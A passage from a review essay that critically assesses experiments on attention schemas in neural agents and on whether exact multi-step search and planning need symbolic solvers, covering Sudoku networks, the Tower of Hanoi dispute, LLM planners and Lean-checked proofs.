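Wilterson and Graziano trained a small network to play catch on a 10 × 10 grid of pixels. The ball is a single black pixel that takes ten steps to fall from the top row to the bottom, where the agent has a paddle three pixels wide. The ball moves diagonally at first and then, at an unpredictable moment, starts to fall straight down. At every step, each other pixel above the paddle's row has a 50% chance of also being black, which hides the ball. Only a 3 × 3 square, the agent's "attention spotlight", is free of this noise. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent has to steer the spotlight from then on.

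At each step, the agent gains half a point if the spotlight contains the ball and loses half a point if it does not. It gains 2 points for catching the ball and loses 2 for missing it. A perfect game is therefore worth 7 points, 5 for tracking and 2 for the catch.

The attention schema is a second 10 × 10 grid, blank except for a 3 × 3 black square that shows where the spotlight is. The agent received both grids as a list of 200 unlabeled inputs and could remember earlier steps of the game. Wilterson and Graziano trained the agent on 150,000 games and repeated the training five times from different random weights.

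With the schema, the agent scored about 3.5 for tracking and 0.8 for catching, which means it kept the spotlight on the ball for about 85% of the steps and caught about 70% of the balls. Its scores fell when Wilterson and Graziano filled the spotlight with noise, so it was clearly using the spotlight.

Blanking out the schema grid in an agent that had trained with it sharply reduced performance, which is not surprising because the agent had learned to rely on the grid. A more informative test used an agent that trained with a blank grid from the start. It reached a tracking score of only about 0.4, meaning the ball was in its spotlight about 54% of the time.

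Wilterson and Graziano are right that the second agent had the information it needed, because the spotlight is a clean patch in a noisy picture, but that patch is hard to find. Nine noisy pixels contain at most one black pixel about 2% of the time, and the spotlight can be in 64 places, so an average picture has at least one other patch that looks just as clean. The agent could rule out false patches by comparing successive pictures, since the real spotlight moves only one square at a time, but it would have to learn how, whereas the schema grid showed the spotlight's position directly.

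Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or longer training might make the schema unnecessary. A record of the agent's own moves might have done so too. The agent's memory held past pictures but not past moves. With those moves and a known starting point, it could have worked out where the spotlight was. The experiment shows that a small network learns to control its attention far more easily when it is given the location of its attention, but not that a network would build such a model for itself.

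### A schema the agent has to build

Piefke and colleagues changed the game to find out. The 3 × 3 square in the second grid still started in the same place as the spotlight but no longer followed it automatically. The agent moved the square with separate actions and got no reward for putting it anywhere in particular, so it could use the square to track its attention, use it for something else or ignore it. They also used a larger network, removed its memory, and made the spotlight and the square move down one row at every step, either straight or diagonally. An agent could now earn at most 4 points for tracking.

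| Version of the agent | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the square freely | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, but the square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, but without the square | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with a square that always follows the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent that controlled the square kept the ball in its spotlight for about 97% of the steps. The agent trained without a square did so for about 45% and caught 29% of the balls, roughly what a motionless paddle covering three of the ten columns would catch.

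To test whether the free square had become an attention schema, Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to predict which of 64 positions the spotlight was in. The networks were right 60% of the time when given only the picture and 81% when also given the square. The square carried some of this information automatically, because it started in the right place and moved down at the right speed. Given only the square, the networks were right 40% of the time when it moved at random and 61% when the agent controlled it.

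The square gave inexact information about the spotlight's position that was useful in combination with the picture. The agent did as well with this information as with a perfect copy of the position. This fits AST, in which the schema is a rough sketch of attention, and weakens the case for storing an exact record.

The benefit also depended on the amount of noise. Piefke and colleagues trained one agent at each of five levels, from no noise to a field that was completely black outside the spotlight. With no noise, the agent can see the ball anywhere, and the spotlight must be nearby because the agent has been following the ball. With maximum noise, the spotlight is the only pale patch in a black field. At intermediate levels, many patches could be the spotlight, so the agent needs the hints. Making the square move at random did the most harm at 50% noise, while the square added most to the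 guesses about the spotlight's position at 25%. Five agents are too few to make much of that difference.

In the completely black field, the agent's square still carried information about its attention, but moving the square at random hardly affected the agent's score. A network can therefore contain a readable model of its attention without depending on it, so finding such a schema in another network doesn't show that the network uses it.

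These results answer part of the objection to the first experiment, since the agent learned to keep track of its attention without being given a ready-made answer. But the square helped it a great deal, because it was the same size as the spotlight, started in the same place and had the same three moves. The square also gave the agent, which had no memory, somewhere to keep information between steps. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a memory or a larger network might reduce the need for a schema. Wilterson and Graziano's agent had a memory and still benefited, but that agent was much smaller, so neither experiment shows what a large agent with a memory would need. Each score in the table comes from a single agent playing 2,000 test games, and training the agents again might produce different scores.

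### Predicting attention and masking it

The spotlight is a very simple form of attention. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, used the standard formula with queries, keys and values, in games where several agents cooperate. Bengio took part in this work. Each agent sees part of the scene, divided into patches, and attention determines how much each patch contributes to its next action. The team added a controller, a recurrent network that keeps a state from one step to the next, and compared five ways of connecting it:

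| Arrangement | What determines the agent's action |
|---|---|
| Attention without a controller | What attention selects from the scene |
| Controller before attention | What attention selects from the controller's output |
| Attention before controller | The controller's output, based on what attention selects |
| Controller and attention in parallel | Both outputs |
| Attention schema | What attention selects after the controller has modified it |

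In the last arrangement the controller has two jobs. It learns to predict the output of attention, by minimising this loss:

(h′ − h)²

Here h is the vector that attention produces and h′ is the prediction. The controller also produces a mask, which gives each attention weight a 1 to keep it or a 0 to remove it. If the weights on three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, the second patch contributes nothing, which softmax can't achieve by itself.

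In the game GhostRun, the agents lose points for every ghost that any of them can see. The attention schema did best over ten training runs with different random seeds, in both familiar and altered surroundings. It also did best in MazeCleaners, where two agents clean a 13 × 13 maze together. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantages "marginal".

They also tried variations on the schema. Removing the mask made the agents do worse, as did applying it to their actions or to the output of attention instead of to the attention weights. Agents that acted on the predicted output of attention did about as well as those with the original schema, so the prediction was evidently accurate enough to be useful.

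None of the variations kept the mask but dropped the prediction, and only the prediction makes the controller a model of attention. An agent might do slightly better just because it can switch off distracting patches, or because the mask adds parameters that the other arrangements lack. The experiment also does not show that an agent uses its schema to work out what its partners are attending to. AST predicts that it would, but Liu and colleagues left that question for later work.

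### Attention that other networks can read

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how well one network could recognize another's attention patterns. They adapted the schema from GhostRun to networks that classify photographs, for example as showing a golf ball or a garbage truck. They recorded the attention weights of one network, the sender, and made a scrambled copy of each recording. They then trained another network, the receiver, to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones. The receiver had already learned to classify a different pair of objects, and only its last layers could change during the new training. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

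| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Each figure is an average of 27 measurements. A schema helped a little in the receiver and much more in the sender. Learning to predict its own attention seems to have made a network's attention easier for others to recognise.

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, offer an explanation. They trained networks to classify images or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict some of their own internal activations:

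L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²

L_c is the classification error, a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activations more predictable. Similarly, a commuter can better predict when she will get to work by studying every timetable or by taking the same train each day.

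The networks became simpler by two measures of complexity, and generally more so when training gave self-prediction more weight. They did not become more accurate on handwritten digits, and the smallest networks failed at the main task when self-prediction had too much weight. The benefit here comes from the training, which simplifies the network even if nothing uses the prediction. A schema could make a network a better partner in this way without giving it better control of its attention.

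The mask may also explain some of the effect in the table. Farrell and colleagues recorded the schema networks' attention after the mask had set some weights to zero. Scrambling might be easier to spot in a pattern of zeros than in a smooth spread of weights, even if the network had learned nothing about its own attention. As with GhostRun, testing networks with a mask but no prediction would help settle this.

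The photographs are a more direct test of whether a schema improves a network's use of its own attention, and the schema made no significant difference on them. Networks with and without a schema classified images about equally well and were equally good at learning a second pair of objects. Farrell and colleagues argue from these results that added complexity does not explain the advantage with attention recordings. Their argument is reasonable, though the tests could easily have missed a small difference. The results are also evidence against the idea that a model of attention generally helps a network to attend.

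In their last experiment, two networks took turns colouring the same image without knowing which pixels the other was about to choose. They shared this reward:

R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

Twenty new pixels with no overlap would earn 10 points, but one overlapping pixel would reduce this to 3.7. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels and its partner learned to colour more and more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema made the first network predictable. That network may also have been easy to avoid simply because it coloured so few pixels.

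*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a 2026 position paper by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, says that attention schemas have consistently improved performance in cooperative tasks. It cites the two catch experiments, GhostRun and the colouring game. The claim overstates the evidence, because the agents that played catch had no partners. The evidence for cooperation comes from a few small games that all used the same combination of prediction and mask.

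### A codebook of attention patterns

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put a different kind of schema inside transformers. It uses a codebook like the one that rounds messages between modules, but here the codebook rounds attention itself:

1. The transformer compares queries with keys and calculates its attention scores as usual.
2. An encoder compresses the scores, and ASAC replaces the result with the nearest entries in the codebook.
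3. A decoder reconstructs the scores from those entries.
4. ASAC adds the reconstruction to the original scores, and softmax turns the total into weights.

Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and success at the main task, so the codebook ends up holding a limited set of common attention patterns. ASAC learned faster and reached higher accuracy than an ordinary transformer on a range of image-classification tasks.

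Saxena and colleagues also trained single networks to do more than one task, with a label saying which task to do. In one case, the network looked at three clusters of dots and had to say either whether they formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of them were in the upper half of the image. The ordinary transformer received the label with the image, while ASAC could receive it with the image, in the decoder or in both. The percentages of correct answers were:

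| Tasks | Ordinary transformer | ASAC, label with image | ASAC, label in decoder | ASAC, label in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of dots | 78.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Questions about coloured shapes | 63.2 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Odd or even, prime or composite digits | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Everyday objects and house numbers | 85.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| Eight eye conditions | 83.4 | 83.5 | 75.6 | 79.3 |

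The gain on the clusters of dots is large whichever way ASAC receives the label. The other rows are less impressive, because the best result was picked from three attempts. On the eye conditions, the most realistic of these tasks, one version of ASAC matched the ordinary transformer and two did clearly worse.

Results on deliberately altered images were also mixed. ASAC resisted one attack better on all four image sets. Against a simpler attack, it did better on pictures of clothing, worse on one set of everyday objects, and better on the other two sets only when the alterations were small.

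Saxena and colleagues controlled for extra parameters more carefully than the earlier studies. In the image experiments, they widened the ordinary transformers until both kinds of network had almost the same number of parameters. They did not do this when they added ASAC to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 58.7% to 62.4%, while its scores for judging the similarity of two sentences barely changed. Most of the image results come from three training runs and the language results from five.

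Even with equal parameter counts, the comparison does not show that the benefit comes from modelling attention. Rounding messages also improved generalisation in Liu and Lamb's work, without any attention schema. ASAC reconstructs the attention scores that the network has just calculated and does not predict where attention will go next. A useful comparison would be a transformer with an equally large codebook somewhere other than its attention scores.

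### A language model that returns to the subject

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that a large language model can control its attention without an added schema. While models were answering questions, the researchers added a vector for an unrelated concept to their activations at every token, a technique called activation steering. In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability, though with a stray reference to optics.

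The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials with steering, and never restarted in 7,892 trials without it. Four smaller models restarted and improved their answers less than 1% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 internal features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching these features off reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce it.

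The researchers, who include Graziano, compare the behaviour to the way people notice a distraction and redirect their attention. But a model can also detect that it is off topic by reading what it has written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the disturbed model did. Reading probably explains most of the restarts, but less of the improvement that follows them. After restarting, the model resisted the continuing disturbance better than it did when the researchers supplied on-topic text of the same length. They estimate that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement.

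The rest could come from internal monitoring of the subject, but the experiment doesn't show that this monitoring is a model of attention. McKenzie and colleagues say that some of the 26 features may respond to the structure of a text or to corrections in it. They also trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction. It then restarted more often but was no more likely to improve its answer, so it had learned to write like a system that monitors itself without getting better at returning to the subject.

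### What would test Kautz's version

None of these networks decodes concepts into symbols for its own use, and none starts deliberating in response to a goal. We can infer little about a schema like Kautz's, which would contain the symbol Ball, even from the large effect in the game of catch. The agent had difficulty tracking its attention spotlight, and the symbol Ball would not have provided the spotlight's location.

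ASAC comes closest to having symbols, because its codes are discrete. The network used noticeably different codes for photographs of objects and for house numbers, but similar ones for all eight eye conditions. But each code stands for a pattern of attention rather than a thing such as cheese or a wall, so a solver couldn't use it. The features in the language-model study have readable labels, such as "body positions". However, a separate program extracts the features for the researchers, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that the labels are often unreliable.

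Training rewards the agents in the games for certain results, but they choose every move in the same way. They have no slower process that a goal could start.

A direct test could combine the noisy grid with Kautz's maze. A mouse would see clearly only where it was attending, and most of the time it would follow familiar corridors. Occasionally 12 pieces of cheese would appear, and the mouse would earn more for collecting them all by a shorter route, a problem suited to a solver. Every network in the test would have the same solver, the same number of parameters, and a decoder that could turn the scene into symbols and relations.

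Half of the networks would learn to predict their own attention. The other half would learn to predict some of their other activations, so that both halves were under the same pressure to become simpler. In each half, some networks would start the solver whenever a goal symbol appeared in the schema or an equivalent store, and others would learn when to start it. If the networks that modelled their attention found shorter routes, or gave the solver fewer wrong maps, the attention model would be the likely reason. Comparing the two ways of starting the solver would show whether the goal trigger helps. Each version would need at least ten training runs.

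The researchers should also intervene directly. Normandale and colleagues suggest finding a part of a network that seems to model its attention, disturbing it, and checking whether the network's priorities and its reports about them both change. In the maze, the researchers could delete Go_To(Cheese) from the schema while leaving the mouse's attention on the cheese. If the search still started, something other than the schema would be triggering it. They could also let the mouse watch another mouse run for the cheese and check that the solver stays idle.

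## Does exact multi-step search need symbols?

The experiments on attention schemas do not test the other half of Kautz's proposal, the solver. He holds that long, exact search needs discrete symbols and a program that manipulates them by rule. Others think a trained network can search well enough in vectors or written text. Searching involves both finding an answer and verifying it, and the case for symbols is much stronger for verifying.

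### How errors add up

A process that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step increases that chance to about 90%, but over 1,000 steps it falls back to about 37%. Higher accuracy therefore allows more steps before an error is likely, but errors still accumulate.

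Checking helps more. Suppose a process gets 99% of its steps right, a checker catches nine out of ten errors, and the process repeats any step the checker rejects. About one step in 1,000 ends up wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. A perfect checker would raise it to 100%, and the process would need to repeat only about one step in the 100.

A multi-step search can make a mistake that doesn't show up until later. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 block must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. A program might guess that a square contains a 4 when a 7 is also still possible. If the guess is wrong, the contradiction may appear only a dozen steps later, when no square in some row can hold a 9. The program then has to go back to the guess, erase everything that followed from it and try the 7. To do this, it needs an exact record of which digits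 were clues and which depended on the guess.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue of trained networks. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a small network filled in 86% of Sudoku squares correctly and completed 63.5% of the grids, so it must have made many mistakes in the grids it failed. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed only about one grid in 180,000. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to how often a network solves a whole problem.

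### Small networks that revise their answers

That network was a Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a design that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced for solving puzzles without writing out any reasoning. It has 27 million parameters and two modules, a fast one with state z_L and a slow one with state z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module updates once, and the cycle repeats. The network then reads an answer from z_H. It can run up to 16 rounds, each starting from where the last one stopped. Training compares the answer with the correct solution after every round, a method called deep supervision, so the network learns to improve its current draft.

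Wang and colleagues tested the HRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles on which a good solver has to backtrack 22 times on average. They trained it on 1,000 puzzles, plus variants made by shuffling digits and rows without breaking the rules. The HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none. In their abstract, they mention nearly perfect Sudoku results alongside the figure of 1,000 examples, but those results came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

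Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single network of two layers, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps a draft answer, y, and a vector for working, z. It updates z six times using the puzzle, the draft and the previous working, then uses the result to update y. It does all this three times per round. The percentages of test puzzles solved were:

| Network | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
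|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| TRM with attention | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| TRM without attention | 87.4 | 0.0 |

The version without attention worked best on the 9 × 9 puzzle but was useless on the 30 × 30 mazes, because its fixed connections between squares don't suit the larger grid.

Deep supervision seems to matter more than the arrangement of modules. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis in which deep supervision raised the HRM's accuracy on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from 19% to 39%. The two-speed design raised it only from 35.7% to 39%. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes an even simpler network that passes one state through two layers in random order. It solved 87.2% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, but when trained without deep supervision it memorised its training puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

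This result also complicates an explanation of why the TRM works. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the separate draft, the TRM's score fell to 71.9%, apparently because the network had to store its answer and its intermediate work in the same vector. But the random network succeeded with one vector. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) mentions a conjecture that the draft helps by giving the network access to its earlier steps. If so, there may be other ways to provide that access.

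These networks are good evidence against the claim that a search with many wrong turns must use symbols. They also learned the rules of Sudoku from examples, whereas someone has to write them into a symbolic solver. But a solver completes every valid puzzle, while the best TRM fails on about one in eight. The model also receives its clues as digits, so it doesn't have to decode them from pictures.

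The skill doesn't transfer well either. The HRM that completed 63.5% of 9 × 9 grids completed no 4 × 4 grids and got only 29% of their squares right, when guessing would get 25%. A solver can use the same few rules of Sudoku for both sizes. Its digits are also interchangeable symbols, so swapping every 3 with every 8 in the clues swaps them in the answer too. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* proposes building this property into the network.

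The mazes are a weaker test of search because the numbering procedure that found the mouse's cheese would solve them almost instantly, even though their shortest routes are more than 110 squares long. They do test whether a network can carry out a long procedure exactly. The scores may be slightly too low. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the usual scoring penalises a valid route that differs from the stored one.

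Language models can also reason in vectors. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to use its last internal vector as its next input instead of turning it into a word. On a logic task that required looking ahead, it got 97% right, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out its reasoning. A vector may be able to represent several possible next steps at once, while a written word commits the model to one. On school mathematics, the model got 34% right with vectors and 43% with written reasoning.

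### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models handled small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to solve such problems in general.

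A constant rate of small slips could produce much of this collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish 88% of games with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. Giving such a model the algorithm would not help, because its errors would come from carrying out a method it already had. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, playing with 7 disks. Its first 22 moves were correct, but on move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, an invalid move that a few lines of code could have rejected. It continued with invalid moves, then stated after move 63 that it had finished.

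*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but little thought, since each move is easy to work out. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses a widely shared reply to Apple as an AI-generated joke full of errors. But the result about programs doesn't depend on who wrote it up, and it fits Marcus's view, because the models knew the algorithm but needed a conventional program to carry it out reliably.

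Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so answer length could not be the obstacle, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. A checker that tests only whether each move is legal would not have caught this.

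The other test was a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. Apple had included versions with six or more pairs and three seats, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. With four seats, Gemini solved versions with as many as 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, where there are few ways to succeed. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a search is.

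### Language models as planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models than the ones in that dispute. They gave the models no tools and 360 new planning problems, such as delivering packages and rearranging blocks, written in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions, starting states and goals. A symbolic program checked every plan. For comparison, they also ran three classical planners, which are symbolic search programs, for up to 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

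| System | Problems solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Best classical planner (Scorpion Maidu) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-3.5, from 2022, solved none. For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced words such as "drive" and "truck" with random strings. This makes no difference to a symbolic planner, so the drop in the other scores measures how much the language models relied on the words' meanings. Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random strings, but it solved only seven fewer problems on the four kinds it didn't recognise.

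GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. A process with 99% accuracy per step and no corrections would have about a 1 in 35 million chance of doing that. The compounding-error arithmetic is still correct, but current models make far fewer errors, or correct more of them, than this example assumes.

Results varied widely by type of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with 31 for the best planner. It solved 16 problems about planetary rovers, compared with 34 for the best planner. Corrêa and colleagues found that language models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, which suggests that they often find a general method and apply it. Such a method makes a long search unnecessary, but not every problem has one.

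*Planning with Transformers* (2026) found a similar contrast in transformers trained specifically for planning. They solved every test problem with 6 to 22 blocks when trained on 30 or more examples. In the Tower of Hanoi, their success rate fell unevenly from 100% to 33% as the researchers withheld more of the examples from training.

The test favoured language models by accepting any valid plan, since classical planners keep a decisive lead when the task is to find the shortest one. The language models also needed far more computing power. DeepSeek-R1 takes up over 1,000 GiB of memory, while each planner had 8 GiB and typically finished within seconds when it succeeded. A model with a solver as a tool would avoid much of this computation.

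### A robot with a planner

The most widely quoted recent result in favour of symbols comes from a simulated robot arm. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, had it play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. One system used a symbolic planner to choose the moves and small trained networks to carry them out. The alternative was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They tested π0 both with the instruction to play the game and with an optimal plan that it received one step at a time. The success rates, in percent, were:

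| System | One move | Three blocks (7 moves) | Four blocks (15 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with trained skills | 99 | 95 | 78 |
| π0, told to play | 87 | 34 | 0 |
| π0, given the optimal plan | 59.6 | 0 | 0 |

The single-move success rates in the first column explain nearly all of the gap between 95% and 34%, so the gap is weak evidence for symbolic planning. If moves fail independently, a robot that succeeds at 99% of single moves should finish the three-block game 93% of the time, and one that succeeds at 87% should finish it 38% of the time. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to poor movements, such as missed grasps, rather than to a wrong order of moves. π0 also won no games when it had a perfect plan.

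The four-block game is better evidence. The planner's system trained on 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and no complete games. It used a symbolic program to extract the rules from those moves, then planned the four-block game. π0 trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games, and its training used about 80 times as much energy. With four blocks, it tended to repeat the three-block routine. But it did so even when its instructions were correct, so planning was not its only problem.

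Marcus reads the experiment as support for the Apple paper. The experiment supports dividing the work between a planner and trained skills, but the planner does not have to be symbolic. Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to plan from pictures of the blocks, and 84% of its 50 plans were optimal. The other 16% were invalid, errors that a symbolic planner with the correct rules would avoid.

### Proofs written by networks and checked by a program

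Mathematicians have recently combined networks and symbolic programs differently, with the network doing most of the searching. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

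If one line in a million were wrong, the proof would contain about 43 errors, any of which might invalidate it. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, verified every logical step. An agent could therefore fail many times without harming the result. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published mathematics, which human readers had missed or left unresolved.

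An earlier project did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that people leave out steps that seem obvious, but Lean requires all of them. The agents therefore had to find a great many missing steps, although the main ideas came from a known proof.

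These projects weaken Kautz's claim that the search should be symbolic. They strengthen the case for using symbols to check each step, because Lean can establish whether a step is valid and similarity between vectors cannot. Belle and Marcus describe a system that falls between neural and symbolic search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model guides a search through formal proofs in Lean.

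Networks can also use checked proofs to show that something is impossible, which no number of failed attempts can do, as long as a proof of manageable length exists. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples would be about 50 trillion tokens at four characters each, so a solver remains far more practical for that kind of problem. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem's formal statement matches its intended meaning, just as a solver could not detect that the clause about Ben's lift was backwards.

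### Getting from pictures to symbols

Decoding errors add up just as reasoning errors do. If a Sudoku has 30 handwritten clues and a decoder reads each one correctly 99% of the time, only 74% of puzzles will reach the solver without a mistake.

SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, seemed to show that a network could jointly learn to read the digits and reason about them. It contains a layer that behaves like a satisfiability solver but uses continuous values, so gradients can pass through it, and the layer learns the rules from solved examples. Connected to an image-recognition network, SATNet solved about 63% of Sudokus made of handwritten digits, apparently without labels for the digit images.

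In 2020 Oscar Chang, Lampros Flokas and Hod Lipson found that SATNet's training data had included labels for the digit images. The solution to each puzzle included the clue squares, so the network could learn that an image was a 5 by comparing it with the answer in the same square. When they removed these labels, accuracy fell to 0%. SATNet could learn rules for symbols it already had, but without the labels it could not learn from solved puzzles which symbol each picture stood for.

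In 2021 Sever Topan, David Rolnick and Xujie Si trained a network to group similar digit images before it saw any puzzles, and SATNet then worked without the leaked labels. This resembles Kautz's division of labour, with similarity used to form the symbols and rules used to combine them. But the contents of a kitchen don't sort into groups as neatly as handwritten digits, which have only ten classes.

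Recent systems have an easier start because their vision-language models, which process pictures and text, have already learned names for most ordinary things. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), such a model looks for the few facts that matter to a household task and writes them in the planning language PDDL. A symbolic search then makes the plan. The system completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulated home and 90.3–97.8% in another. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) compared this approach with asking a vision-language model for the plan directly. Symbolic search did much better in every setting, including blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. This comparison is a fairer test of planning than the robot arm, because grasping errors don't affect the score.

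*A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) describes a planner designed to keep gradients, as SATNet does. Facts can be partly true while it plans. After each short stretch of planning, it turns the result into definite actions, carries them out and starts again from the exact new state. This prevents small uncertainties from building up over a long plan. Starting from a correct symbolic description, the planner solved 596 of 600 problems with three to five blocks, and all four failures involved five blocks.

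### Symbol-like operations inside a transformer

A network might also develop something like symbols without a separate program. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Yukang Yang and colleagues, examines how language models continue patterns such as "cup, road, cup; lamp, hill, …". The third item repeats the first, whatever the items are, so the answer is "lamp".

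Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its role, so "lamp" becomes something like "first item". Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles and predict that "first item" comes next. Heads in the later layers look up which word has that role and produce "lamp". Interfering with these heads changed the answers as expected, so the model was using the roles to produce its answers.

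The roles resemble the variables in a symbolic rule, like the X, Y and Z of the railway rule. But the patterns had only three items, and the heads still work by blending and comparing vectors. The network applied an abstract rule only once or twice, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could apply one a million times without an error.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Paul Smolensky and colleagues designed a language for writing symbolic programs and a compiler that turns each program into the weights of a transformer, which then carries out the program exactly. They also proved that the language can express any computation, given enough time and memory. So the transformer architecture does not rule out exact symbol processing. But the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi suggests that in 2025 ordinary training usually did not produce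 it, at least over hundreds of steps.

### Which tasks suit which design

A solver is the best choice when the rules are known, the facts are already in symbols, and the answer must be the best possible or must rule out every alternative, as in assigning flight crews. A network is better when nobody has written down the rules, or when experience suggests a good answer that is easy to check. Many tasks fall between these cases. The proof projects, in which a network proposes steps and a program rejects the bad ones, are a promising model for them.

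None of this evidence favours putting the solver inside the network. Every solver and checker in these experiments would work equally well as an external tool, and none needed a goal to appear in an attention schema before it ran.

The existing comparisons also give the two sides very different resources. Sudoku networks have to learn rules that solvers receive in advance, while language models use far more computing power than the planners they compete with. A better test would use the same problems, the same statement of the rules and the same energy budget per problem, with the energy for training reported separately. It would compare four designs:

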